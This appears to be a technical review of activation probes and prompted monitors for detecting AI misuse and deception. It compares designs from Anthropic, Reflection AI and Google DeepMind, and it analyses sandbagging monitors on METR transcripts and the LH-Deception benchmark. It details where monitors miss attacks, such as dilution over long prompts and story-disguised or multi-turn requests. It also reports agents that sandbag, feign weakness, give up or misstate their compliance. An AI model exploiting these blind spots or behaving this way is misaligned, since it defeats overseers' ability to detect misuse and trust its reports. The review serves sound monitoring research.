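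### What each part of the training adds

Cunningham and colleagues tested variants of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to obtain information about weapons. They set each variant's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The full version let through about 1.4% of the attacks. A probe with neither averaging nor weighting did worst, and adding either helped, but less than adding both. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. The weighted loss beat the 2025 method of training on the highest score so far. Using fewer of the model's layers made the probe worse.

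These tests counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful text had appeared. The results are therefore evidence that weighting and averaging improve detection, but not that they make alarms come at the right moment.

### Refusals and cost on real traffic

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. A false alarm from the probe usually leads to some extra computing rather than a refusal. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

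| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and clear. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries, where the previous system's rate would predict 1.7.

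Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline is the 0.38% reported in 2025, which was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. The drop from that version is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two exchange classifiers without a probe. The 0.05% also counts all refusals, some of which were presumably correct.

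### When a few technical words are enough

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, a weakness that escalation hides. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the weighted loss. The loss gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a few technical terms can decide the verdict, and experts use the same terms for legitimate work. They doubt that more examples alone would fix the problem, because the earlier training data already contained many harmless scientific exchanges. Their team includes Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, who led the work on Anthropic's newer system.

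Their replacement averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and compares that average with the label. For harmless exchanges, they add a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows vary widely, which discourages isolated spikes. They omit the penalty for harmful exchanges because harm can appear in several separate places, and applying the penalty there made detection worse.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the new method improved the detection rate for harmful exchanges by 35.55% over earlier streaming probes. The AUC rose from 97.4% to about 98.2%. These gains come from tests on dangerous science, where exchanges average about 3,000 tokens. On more general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the method barely improved on Anthropic's probe. He and colleagues suggest that a streaming probe can't gather enough evidence from short texts, though the definition of harm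 was also vaguer in that data.

The method is meant to require several pieces of evidence, but its formula doesn't guarantee this. Consecutive windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens. If one token scores +40 and all the tokens around it score −1, every window containing it averages about +1.6, and all eight selected windows can depend on that one token. The penalty may therefore account for some of the effect that He and colleagues attribute to the eight windows.

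### How Reflection AI labels chunks

An exchange of 3,000 tokens is short compared with an agent's transcript. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on agent transcripts with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. The monitor, Iris Cyber Probe, reads the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam to detect cybersecurity misuse, such as an attempt to destroy a company's records. Training on long text should help with the problem Kramár and colleagues found when they moved probes from short prompts to long ones. However, a single label for a transcript this long would give little indication of where the misuse occurred.

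Language models made the chunk labels in two steps. In the first, a model read the complete transcript and split it at paragraph, sentence or code boundaries. It kept together text that served the same operation and started a new chunk when the intent or behaviour changed. A chunk can therefore contain both an agent's reasoning and the command that follows. Alfano and colleagues chose this so that an alarm during the reasoning would count as correct. If only the command were labelled, the same alarm would count as a false alarm.

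In the second step, a judge read the transcript up to the end of each chunk and answered a fixed series of questions about the cybersecurity policy. When an answer was uncertain, the judge moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A chunk received a label only if every remaining path led to the same verdict. Unlabelled chunks stayed in the training text as context, but the probe was not scored on them. Very few chunks went unlabelled, for example 80 of the 16,989 user requests in the test data from real deployments.

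The training set has about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 transcripts, 22% of them harmful. That is about 20 chunks per transcript and one label for every 2,000 tokens, far coarser than the labels for text guards trained on individual tokens.

Alfano and colleagues trained token scores from chunk labels by applying Anthropic's weighted loss inside each chunk, with a temperature of 0.1. In the five-token example, this temperature would give the fifth token more than 99.99% of the weight. In effect, training requires at least one high score in each harmful chunk and lowers the highest score in each harmless one. This includes harmless chunks in harmful transcripts, such as a refusal that follows a dangerous request. Training with one label for the whole transcript would not lower the scores in those chunks.

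### Probes with and without memory

Iris Cyber Probe is a recurrent probe with about 350,000 learned weights. For each token, it reduces the activations to 64 numbers and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which it calculates the score. The amount of computation per token is the same however long the transcript is.

A probe without memory scores each token from that token's activations alone. Those activations still contain some information about earlier text, because Beam computes them partly from earlier tokens. To find out whether a separate memory helps, Alfano and colleagues trained several designs on the same chunk labels. They also tested three general language models prompted with the cybersecurity policy. For every monitor, they set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a validation set.

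The table shows the results on 6,282 test transcripts. Partial AUC covers only false positive rates up to 10%, and is scaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Partial AUC, chunks | Partial AUC, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Mamba-2, another recurrent probe | 93.3% | 12.1% | 0.878 | 0.947 |
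| Recent tokens plus a recurrent memory | 94.2% | 13.2% | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Attention over all earlier tokens | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| No memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Weighted average of all earlier tokens | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 | 0.910 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, prompted | 60.6% | 5.1% | 0.756 | 0.910 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompted | 52.0% | 3.5% | 0.769 | 0.886 |

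The partial AUC is the fairest comparison because the monitors flag different shares of harmless chunks. Adding a recurrent memory raises the probe's partial AUC for locating harm from 0.835 to 0.884, but helps less with recognising whether a transcript is harmful. With 10,000 training chunks, the probes with and without memory performed about equally, and memory improved performance only with larger training sets.

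The probe that takes a weighted average of all earlier tokens did worse than the one with no memory. One explanation is that an alarming token keeps influencing the average long after the conversation has moved on, while a recurrent probe can overwrite what it has stored. The averaging probe flagged a high share of harmless chunks, which fits this explanation, but Alfano and colleagues did not test it.

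### Against a prompted text monitor

At the 5% setting, Iris Cyber Probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, but its higher partial AUC means this doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap was much smaller for full transcripts, where the probe caught 94.1% of harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The chunk-level gap comes mostly from the agent's side of the conversation. Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of harmful requests but only 67.5% of harmful assistance, while the probe caught more than 92% of each.

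The comparison favours the probe because the same process produced both its training labels and the test labels. The probe could learn that process's tendencies, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. Some of the gap may therefore reflect agreement with the labelling process rather than a better ability to recognise harm.

Tests on data from other sources suggest the same caution. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from a public benchmark, all three prompted models had a higher partial AUC than the probe. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. The probe may also have done worse because these are single requests, not parts of long sessions. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, many of them long, the probe flagged only 0.56%. Kimi K3,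 which judged whole sessions, flagged 0.03%.

### The same probe with two kinds of label

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of chunk labels, because all the probes used them. To isolate it, Alfano and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they trained pairs of recurrent probes on the same transcripts, with the same architecture, starting weights and training schedule. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label per transcript, marked harmful if any chunk was harmful. They repeated the comparison with three learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights. The table gives partial AUC, first with chunk labels and then with transcript labels.

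| Learning rate | Locating harmful requests | Locating harmful assistance | Recognising harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.900 / 0.641 | 0.863 / 0.614 | 0.947 / 0.958 |
| 0.001 | 0.896 / 0.654 | 0.860 / 0.624 | 0.943 / 0.960 |
| 0.003 | 0.889 / 0.596 | 0.843 / 0.624 | 0.939 / 0.950 |

Training on chunk labels instead of transcript labels made the probes far better at locating harm, but slightly worse at recognising that a transcript contains harm somewhere. The effect on locating harm was about five times as large as the effect of adding a memory.

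A probe trained on transcript labels probably learns to raise its score once a session looks harmful and to keep it high. The high score would be correct for the transcript as a whole but wrong for its harmless chunks. At the 5% setting, Iris Cyber Probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in harmful transcripts and 0.8% in harmless transcripts. The rate across all harmless chunks was 10.8%, so about half of them must be in harmful transcripts. A monitor that flagged every chunk of each harmful transcript and nothing else would therefore have a false positive rate of about 50% on chunks.

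The experiment doesn't test Anthropic's choice directly, because an exchange is usually much shorter than a whole agent session. Exchange labels show which exchange was harmful, so they should locate harm better than transcript labels. Nobody has yet compared exchange labels with chunk labels in the same way. The transcript labels here were also unusually good, because Alfano and colleagues derived them from the careful chunk labels. A quick verdict on a whole transcript would miss some harmful chunks, and a probe trained on such verdicts might lose its small lead.

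### How early the alarms come

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, but a harmful transcript in the test set has almost nine of them on average, so most come after the first. The share of harmful sessions it would stop in time may therefore differ. The table shows when the probe first raised an alarm in the 2,828 harmful transcripts.

| First alarm | Transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 9.9% |
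| Within the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56.1% |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28.1% |
| Never | 168 | 5.9% |

The probe raised an alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful transcripts. Chunk labels cannot measure the alarm's timing more exactly, because a chunk may contain hundreds of tokens before the harmful ones, and an alarm on any of those earlier tokens counts as correct.

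The labels may also be wrong. Alfano and colleagues read some of the chunks in harmful transcripts that were labeled harmless but flagged by the probe, and many seemed to contain harmful content. Some early alarms may therefore be correct, and the true false positive rate in harmful transcripts may be below 21.0%. The researchers did not correct the labels, so the size of this error is unknown.

In another test, they replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe flagged 1,195 of them, 1,171 before the answer began. It would have been useful against these attacks, but the test provides little evidence about whether the probe can find harm within an answer.

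### Choosing the size of the label

Labels for whole exchanges are easy to get. When a language model is asked to write a particular kind of training example, the request determines the label, and each existing exchange needs only one verdict. Cunningham and colleagues used scores from a large classifier as labels for their probe and found that these worked about as well as the labels from their synthetic data. They needed only about a quarter of their exchanges, because using more did not improve the probe.

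Chunk labels require a model to divide every transcript and then answer several questions about each piece. Reflection AI's probe was still improving at a million chunks, so the best results may require even more labeling. The two probes may differ in how much data they could use because of their designs as well as their labels. After training, the choice between chunk and whole-exchange labels doesn't affect the compute needed to run a probe. With 64 simultaneous users, Iris Cyber Probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model and by 0.6% when it had its own.

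Whether chunk labels are worth collecting depends on what happens after an alarm. In Anthropic's system, an alarm from the probe sends the exchange to a second classifier, which checks the prompt and response again. The probe therefore mainly has to detect that something in the exchange may be harmful, and locating it matters less. An operator who ends the whole session after any alarm also gains little from knowing which chunk caused it, if the alarm comes early enough.

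Chunk labels matter more when the session is supposed to continue. If the agent refuses a harmful request, an operator may want to let the refusal through and keep monitoring. A probe that keeps flagging the rest of the session would block the refusal and any legitimate work that followed. Iris Cyber Probe is much better suited to this than a probe trained on transcript labels, but if the labels are right, at the 5% setting it would still interrupt about one in five of the harmless chunks in a harmful session.

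## Google DeepMind's probes: from short prompts to million-token prompts

Reflection AI trained its probe on agent sessions about as long as the ones it would monitor. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained probes on short prompts, which takes less compute, and then ran them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some probes missed nearly every attack in the long prompts, and others flagged many harmless long prompts. The best probes kept both error rates to a few per cent, mainly because of how they combined their scores for individual tokens.

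### The prompts

The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a user's prompt, and score how likely the prompt is to be a request for help with a cyberattack. The training set has only 3,175 examples. Most are short attacks or ordinary harmless prompts, and 41 are conversations where the user works up to an attack over several turns. Security experts curated and labelled the short attacks, all under 10,000 tokens.

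Four of the nine test sets contain harmless text and measure false alarms: ordinary short prompts, short security questions that resemble attacks (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked), multi-turn conversations about security, and long prompts. The other five contain attacks and measure how many the probes miss: short prompts, long prompts, multi-turn conversations, short attacks disguised with published jailbreaks, and short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

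To build a long harmless prompt, the researchers started with a real coding question from a Google product. They had Gemini recall code repositories on related subjects, kept those with permissive licences, and put the code before or after the question until the prompt nearly filled Gemini's context window. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a short attack at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They discarded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because their harmful requests also appeared in the training data.

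### One threshold for every length

Each probe's threshold minimises a weighted error on a validation set:

E = Σ w_i · e_i / Σ w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on one type of prompt and w_i is its weight: 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. The validation set contains only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the formula reduces to (50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) / 55. A threshold that flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks scores (10 + 60) / 55 = 1.27%. One that flags 1% and misses 8% scores 1.64%, which is worse. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point improves the score only if it lowers the false negative rate by more than ten points.

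Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They used its threshold unchanged on all nine test sets, so the long-prompt results show how a monitor performs when an operator applies it to much longer text without adjusting it.

### Five pooling rules

The simplest probe gives each of the n tokens a score s_j and takes the mean:

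f = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n

A 50-token request makes up less than 0.006% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely moves the mean.

Anthropic had earlier proposed a moving average to help probes with long text. The prompt's final score is the highest value the average reaches:

m_j = 0.5 · s_j + 0.5 · m_(j−1)

If ordinary tokens score −1 and harmful ones +4, the moving average rises from −1 to 1.5 at the first harmful token and to 2.75 at the second, however long the prompt is. A single harmless token that mistakenly scores +4 also raises it to 1.5. This probe is trained with mean pooling and uses the moving average only after training, so its training does little to discourage isolated high scores, unlike Anthropic's later softmax-weighted loss.

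An attention probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, then calculates a value v_j and an importance a_j for each token:

f = Σ exp(a_j) · v_j / Σ exp(a_j)

The full probe has several heads, each with its own values and weights, and adds up their results. Training can teach it to give harmful tokens a large weight, but a long enough prompt still dilutes them. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each have a value of +4 and 1,000 times the weight of every other token, and the other tokens have a value of −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones carry 98% of the weight and the score is +3.9. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they carry 5% and the score is −0.74. The score crosses zero at about 200,000 tokens.

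MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduced, ignores the weights in use and takes the highest value from each head h:

f = Σ_h max_j v_(h,j)

Code that follows a harmful request cannot lower this score, because Gemini's activations for the request don't depend on later text. But each extra token gives every head another chance to produce a high value. If a head's values for harmless tokens were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. Over 20 heads, that difference of 1.6 would add about 32 standard deviations to the total, but the threshold would still be the one for short prompts.

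The fifth rule applies attention within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

f = max_t [ Σ exp(a_j) · v_j / Σ exp(a_j) ], where j runs from t − 9 to t

Ten harmful tokens in a row get their full score in a prompt of any length. A stray token usually has nine neighbours that pull the average down, but one with a very large weight can still dominate its window.

### Errors on short and long prompts

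The table gives results as percentages, first for short prompts and then for long ones. The harmless short prompts are the ordinary ones, not the security questions. Probes have ten heads unless the table gives another number.

| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 → 99.13 | 1.05 → 0.5 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37 → 1.73 | 1.01 → 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 → 87.88 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
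| Trained with attention, maximum per head in use | 8.35 → 0.0 | 1.88 → 43.97 |
| Maximum per head | 15.31 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 7.76 |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 9.51 → 0.0 | 1.12 → 82.14 |
| Rolling means (selected) | 8.58 → 3.03 | 0.7 → 1.23 |
| Rolling means, 20 heads | 11.37 → 5.19 | 0.5 → 1.0 |

A probe's miss rate or false positive rate would be misleading on its own. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks. The 20-head maximum probe caught every long attack but also flagged four fifths of the harmless prompts. The mean-pooled probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so it was almost useless for telling them apart.

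This was hard to predict from results on short prompts, where the attention probe missed about as many attacks as the selected probe and flagged fewer ordinary prompts. It also did about as well as any other design on 12 public classification tasks where the training and test data were alike. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found a different ranking on texts of up to 512 tokens. A probe that read only the last token had an average AUC of 0.952, against 0.885 for the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 for the mean. A developer who chose a pooling rule by testing on short text could easily pick one that fails on long text.

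The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed too many harmful long prompts. They write that the attention probe overtriggers on long prompts, meaning that it flags too many harmless ones, but dilution is the more likely explanation for their results. Overtriggering better describes the probe they trained with attention and then switched to the maximum when they used it. It flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.76% for a probe trained with the maximum from the start.

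The selected probe missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but not necessarily because extra code makes attacks easier to detect. The long attacks use different requests, which may be easier to recognise, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro also missed a smaller share of them when prompted to act as monitors. Taking the maximum over more windows also tends to increase both correct flags and false alarms. The selected probe caught 97% of the long attacks, while the mean-pooled probe missed almost all of the same attacks, so the activations must have contained enough evidence to detect most of them.

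### How much depends on the threshold

An appendix repeats the tests with misses weighted at 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. The 20-head maximum probe then flagged 23.40% of harmless long prompts instead of 82.14%, and missed 0.87% of long attacks. Its scores could therefore separate harmful from harmless long prompts much better than the main results suggest, though part of the improvement may come from selecting a different version of the probe from the 100 trained. Choosing the threshold on long prompts might have helped further, but the study doesn't test this.

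Higher thresholds also changed the selected probe's error rates, so that it missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts. They could not help the mean-pooled probe, which needed a lower threshold and now missed every long attack.

Whether the probes beat prompted language models also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses the lower weight, but changed this because the miss rates were extremely high. Under the original weights, the selected probe had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.88% compared with 1.32%. Under the final weights, Flash has the lower error, at 2.04% compared with 2.64%. The separate error rates are better evidence than the overall figures, which depend on the weights and are hard to check. Applying the final weights to the attention probe's nine published error rates gives about 7.3%, but the reported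 figure is 3.53%.

### Training on long prompts

The researchers also trained an attention probe on data that included long prompts. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts, so attention pooling can work on long text if the training data includes it. The probe may do this by learning to give harmful tokens much higher importance. In the example above, raising the importance of each harmful token by 4.6 would multiply its weight relative to the other tokens by about 100, because e^4.6 ≈ 100. The 50 harmful tokens would then carry 85% of the weight in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on short prompts does little to produce such large differences in importance.

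This training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, mainly because the probe needs the activations of every token and all that data has to be moved. If the short prompts average 1,000 tokens, all 3,175 of them together are about as long as three and a half of the long ones. Their activations can stay in the processor's memory throughout training, whereas those of the long prompts have to be moved in and out in batches. The team wrote software that raised its processor utilization about fivefold.

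Developers train many probes before they deploy one. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times, and an automated search tried about 2,500 designs. A 22-fold increase in cost would therefore affect the whole development process, even if a company of Google's size might accept it for a single training run.

Attention pooling may have other weaknesses that long training data doesn't remove. Alfano and colleagues trained a similar probe that averages all earlier tokens. At their 5% setting, it flagged 1.62% of harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.65% for their probe without memory. However, their task was to locate harm within a session. A lasting influence from earlier text is useful when the task is to detect a harmful request anywhere in a prompt.

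Even the recurrent probe, which was trained on long text, became less accurate as more text came before a chunk, though it remained more accurate than the other monitors. Alfano and colleagues caution that the chunks differed in content as well as position, and only 29 sessions had more than 128,000 tokens before a chunk.

### An automated search for better designs

The other remedy is to change the probe's design and keep the training prompts short. The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from an attention probe and soon produced a version of MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design uses both the highest and lowest values in the prompt. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. Both rates were slightly higher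 than the selected probe's.

Kramár and colleagues present the AlphaEvolve probe as evidence that a probe trained only on short prompts can handle long ones. The probe's weights were learned only from short prompts, but the search that chose its design scored candidates partly on long ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence that probes generalise to lengths their developers have never tested. It does suggest a practical compromise, in which developers use a few long prompts to help choose the design and only short ones for the compute-heavy training.

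The results don't show which design is best. When the researchers resampled the 100 trained versions of each probe, rolling means beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but beat the final AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. These comparisons account for random variation in training but not in the choice of test prompts.

### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

If one in 1,000 long prompts were an attack, only about 7% of the long prompts that the selected probe flagged would be attacks. As in Anthropic's system, a language model can check doubtful cases before the operator refuses a request.

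Kramár and colleagues tested cascades with two thresholds. A cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score is between the two, Gemini classifies the prompt. If 900 of 1,000 prompts score below the lower threshold and 20 score above the upper one, Gemini classifies only the remaining 80.

To find good thresholds, the researchers start with Gemini classifying every prompt, then gradually hand the prompts with the lowest and highest probe scores over to the probe. At each step, they expand whichever end of the score range adds less error per Gemini call avoided. Sometimes this even reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that Gemini gets wrong, which is how a cascade can be more accurate than the language model it uses.

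A cascade in which the probe passed some prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, although the figure in an appendix is about 3%. The uncertainty ranges of most of these settings overlap, so the savings are much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic also found that probes work well as a first stage, although its linear probes alone only matched a separate classifier that was 2% of the monitored model's size.

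A cascade can correct the probe's errors only when the probe's score is uncertain. If dilution gives a long attack the same low score as ordinary code, the system lets it through without sending it to Gemini. Lowering the bottom threshold would send more attacks to Gemini, but also a lot more harmless code. A cascade is therefore a poor substitute for a pooling rule that works on long text. Kramár and colleagues report the cascades' overall error for short and long prompts combined, so we can't tell from it how well they handle long prompts. The savings might also be smaller for long prompts, because a million-token prompt costs far more to check than a short one.

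### Prompted models also differ

The choice of language model matters too. The researchers gave three Gemini models the same instructions, with these results for short and then long prompts:

| Prompted model | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37 → 55.41 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 → 6.06 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01 → 13.42 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

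Flash Lite was much less likely to flag long prompts of either kind than short ones. The other two models showed no comparable drop on the same prompts, which suggests a weakness in Flash Lite itself.

In *The Oversight Gap*, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of accuracy on longer sessions, while the other five monitors stayed level or gained up to 9 points. Qwen-2.5-72B is not a small model, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a monitor handles long sessions.

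The error rates may no longer apply to Google's current models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 3.8 Flash from September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon from October. Newer models may read long prompts better, but any probe that averages over all the tokens would still dilute a signal that appears in only a few of them.

### What the long prompts leave out

The long attacks are almost ideal for a rule based on the worst ten tokens, because each contains a complete harmful request in one place and the surrounding code is mostly irrelevant to the verdict. A real attacker might instead spread a harmful project over many messages, each harmless alone. The activations in a ten-token window carry some information from earlier messages, but the long-prompt test doesn't measure how much this helps.

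The multi-turn results suggest that it doesn't help enough. The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and flagged 11.48% of harmless conversations about security. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34% of the multi-turn attacks. The training set had only 41 multi-turn examples, so a lack of suitable data may explain these errors just as well as pooling does.

The selected probe also struggled with some disguised requests. It missed 42.46% of the short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash (20.65%). But it missed only 2.41% of the attacks that used published jailbreaks, compared with Flash's 8.74%, so neither kind of monitor was consistently better at detecting disguised attacks.

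The long test sets are also small. All the short-trained probes' miss rates match whole numbers of misses out of 231 attacks, so the selected probe's 3.03% is probably 7 misses, and its true miss rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%. Its 1.23% false positive rate is 10 of 812 harmless prompts, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 2.3%. Neither the miss rate nor the false positive rate of the long-trained attention probe fits these totals, which suggests that it was tested on different prompts. The long-trained probe's small lead over the selected probe is therefore weak evidence that training on long prompts improves accuracy.

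All the main results concern cybersecurity, where harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones, and all use whole prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could stop a response partway through, so a rule that works on a million-token prompt might still raise too many false alarms on a response as it is being generated.

### Use in Gemini

Google has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. They report error rates for their experiments but not for the deployed probes, so the accuracy of those probes on real long prompts is unknown. They warn that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and they recommend using probes alongside other safeguards.

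## Deception monitors on whole transcripts and on chunks

Each of Google DeepMind's long attacks has its harmful request in one place, so a probe can find it by looking for the worst ten tokens. An agent's deception may also show in one passage, as when it writes in its reasoning that it will pretend to be a weaker model. But an agent could also report that all its tests passed when a log from 200 messages earlier shows that it never ran them. The report and the log each look ordinary alone, so a monitor must compare them to detect the lie. Cutting the transcript into chunks should therefore help a monitor find the stated plan but make the false report harder to detect. Most of the experiments so far concern deception that shows in one passage.

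### METR's transcripts, whole and in pieces

The August 2026 chunking project on METR's MALT dataset used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and sandbagged in 260. The team deleted each transcript's first message, where the instruction to sandbag would have been. GPT-4.1 mini then scored each transcript from 0 to 100 in two ways, once as a whole and once by taking the highest score among its 20-message chunks. The threshold was 50 for both.

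| What the agent does | Transcripts | Whole-transcript misses that chunks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Solves only part of the task, on instructions to help the user learn | about 50 | about 93% |
| Pretends to be a weaker model, on instructions | about 50 | about 86% |
| Refuses, on instructions | about 50 | about 45% |
| Sabotages the task, on instructions | about 50 | a few |
| Reasons about unneeded aspects of the task, on instructions | 53 | none |
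| Gives up with resources left, without instructions | 17 | none |

The whole-transcript monitor caught only one case that the chunked monitor missed. Neither version caught any of the 70 transcripts in the last two rows. Those 70 are 27% of the sandbagging transcripts, so the chunked monitor caught at most 73%.

The team had expected the two versions to perform equally well, because GPT-4.1 mini accepts a million tokens and can find a planted fact anywhere in them. Their explanation is that the evidence of sandbagging is concentrated in a few turns, which a chunk isolates.

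The absence of false alarms supports this to some extent, because extra chances to produce a high score should have affected harmless transcripts too. However, with no false alarms in 293 harmless transcripts, the true false positive rate could still be about 1%. Chunking also made the model give many verdicts per transcript instead of one, and this extra computation might have helped even if locality did not matter. Asking for several verdicts on the whole transcript would have tested that. Chunking also helped on the shorter transcripts, which suggests that length was not the only problem.

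The team also did not measure where the evidence was. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes one way to study this in a model's reasoning. Its method fixes the reasoning up to a given sentence, samples many continuations and measures the share that are deceptive. That share can rise gradually or jump at a particular sentence. A jump would suggest that one chunk could contain the decisive passage, although a monitor might not flag the sentence that commits a model to deception.

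The categories also limit what the project can show about deception. The largest gain came from agents that were told to leave part of a task to the user, which METR intended as a benign form of sandbagging. With that instruction deleted, the monitor only had to recognise incomplete work. Giving up was the only behaviour that arose without instructions, and neither version of the monitor caught it. Recognising it may require comparing the agent's last messages with resources mentioned much earlier, but the whole-transcript monitor had both and still missed every case. A lower threshold would hardly have helped, because both versions scored all 70 missed transcripts near zero.

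This 30-hour project tried only one small model, one chunk size and one threshold. It included no trained monitor, so it doesn't show whether a guard model trained on whole transcripts would also do better on chunks. A study from May 2026 found that prompted frontier models also miss dangerous agent actions more often in very long transcripts. But robustness to length varies between models, as it did among the three Gemini models that Google DeepMind prompted.

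### When the monitor needs the history

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, found that a deception monitor did better with more context. They simulated a consulting project in which one model worked through 14 connected tasks and another supervised it. Random events, such as an investor's deadline or missing data, put the first model under pressure. A third model, GPT-5, audited the record for deception. In one condition the auditor judged only the step immediately after an event, and in the other it judged each step with the history available. The table shows the share of steps it flagged as deceptive.

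| Model under audit | Single step | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 70.5% | 79.3% |

The average increase is 7.1 percentage points, from 43.2% to 50.3%. The history therefore helped, but without it the auditor still flagged deception 86% as often. The increases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 are small enough to be noise.

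One example shows why the history can matter. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to specify the round when it cited a document. The model eventually wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" while still citing incorrectly. That statement sounds cooperative unless the auditor compares it with the citations and earlier warnings.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how common such cases are. Xu and colleagues write that up to 12.6% of the additional cases involved omissions or misrepresentations several turns after the event. The increase for GPT-4o is also 12.6 points, so this may not be a separate count of delayed deception. The two columns may also cover different steps. The figures with the history match the paper's main results, which cover every step, while the single-step auditor judged only steps that followed an event.

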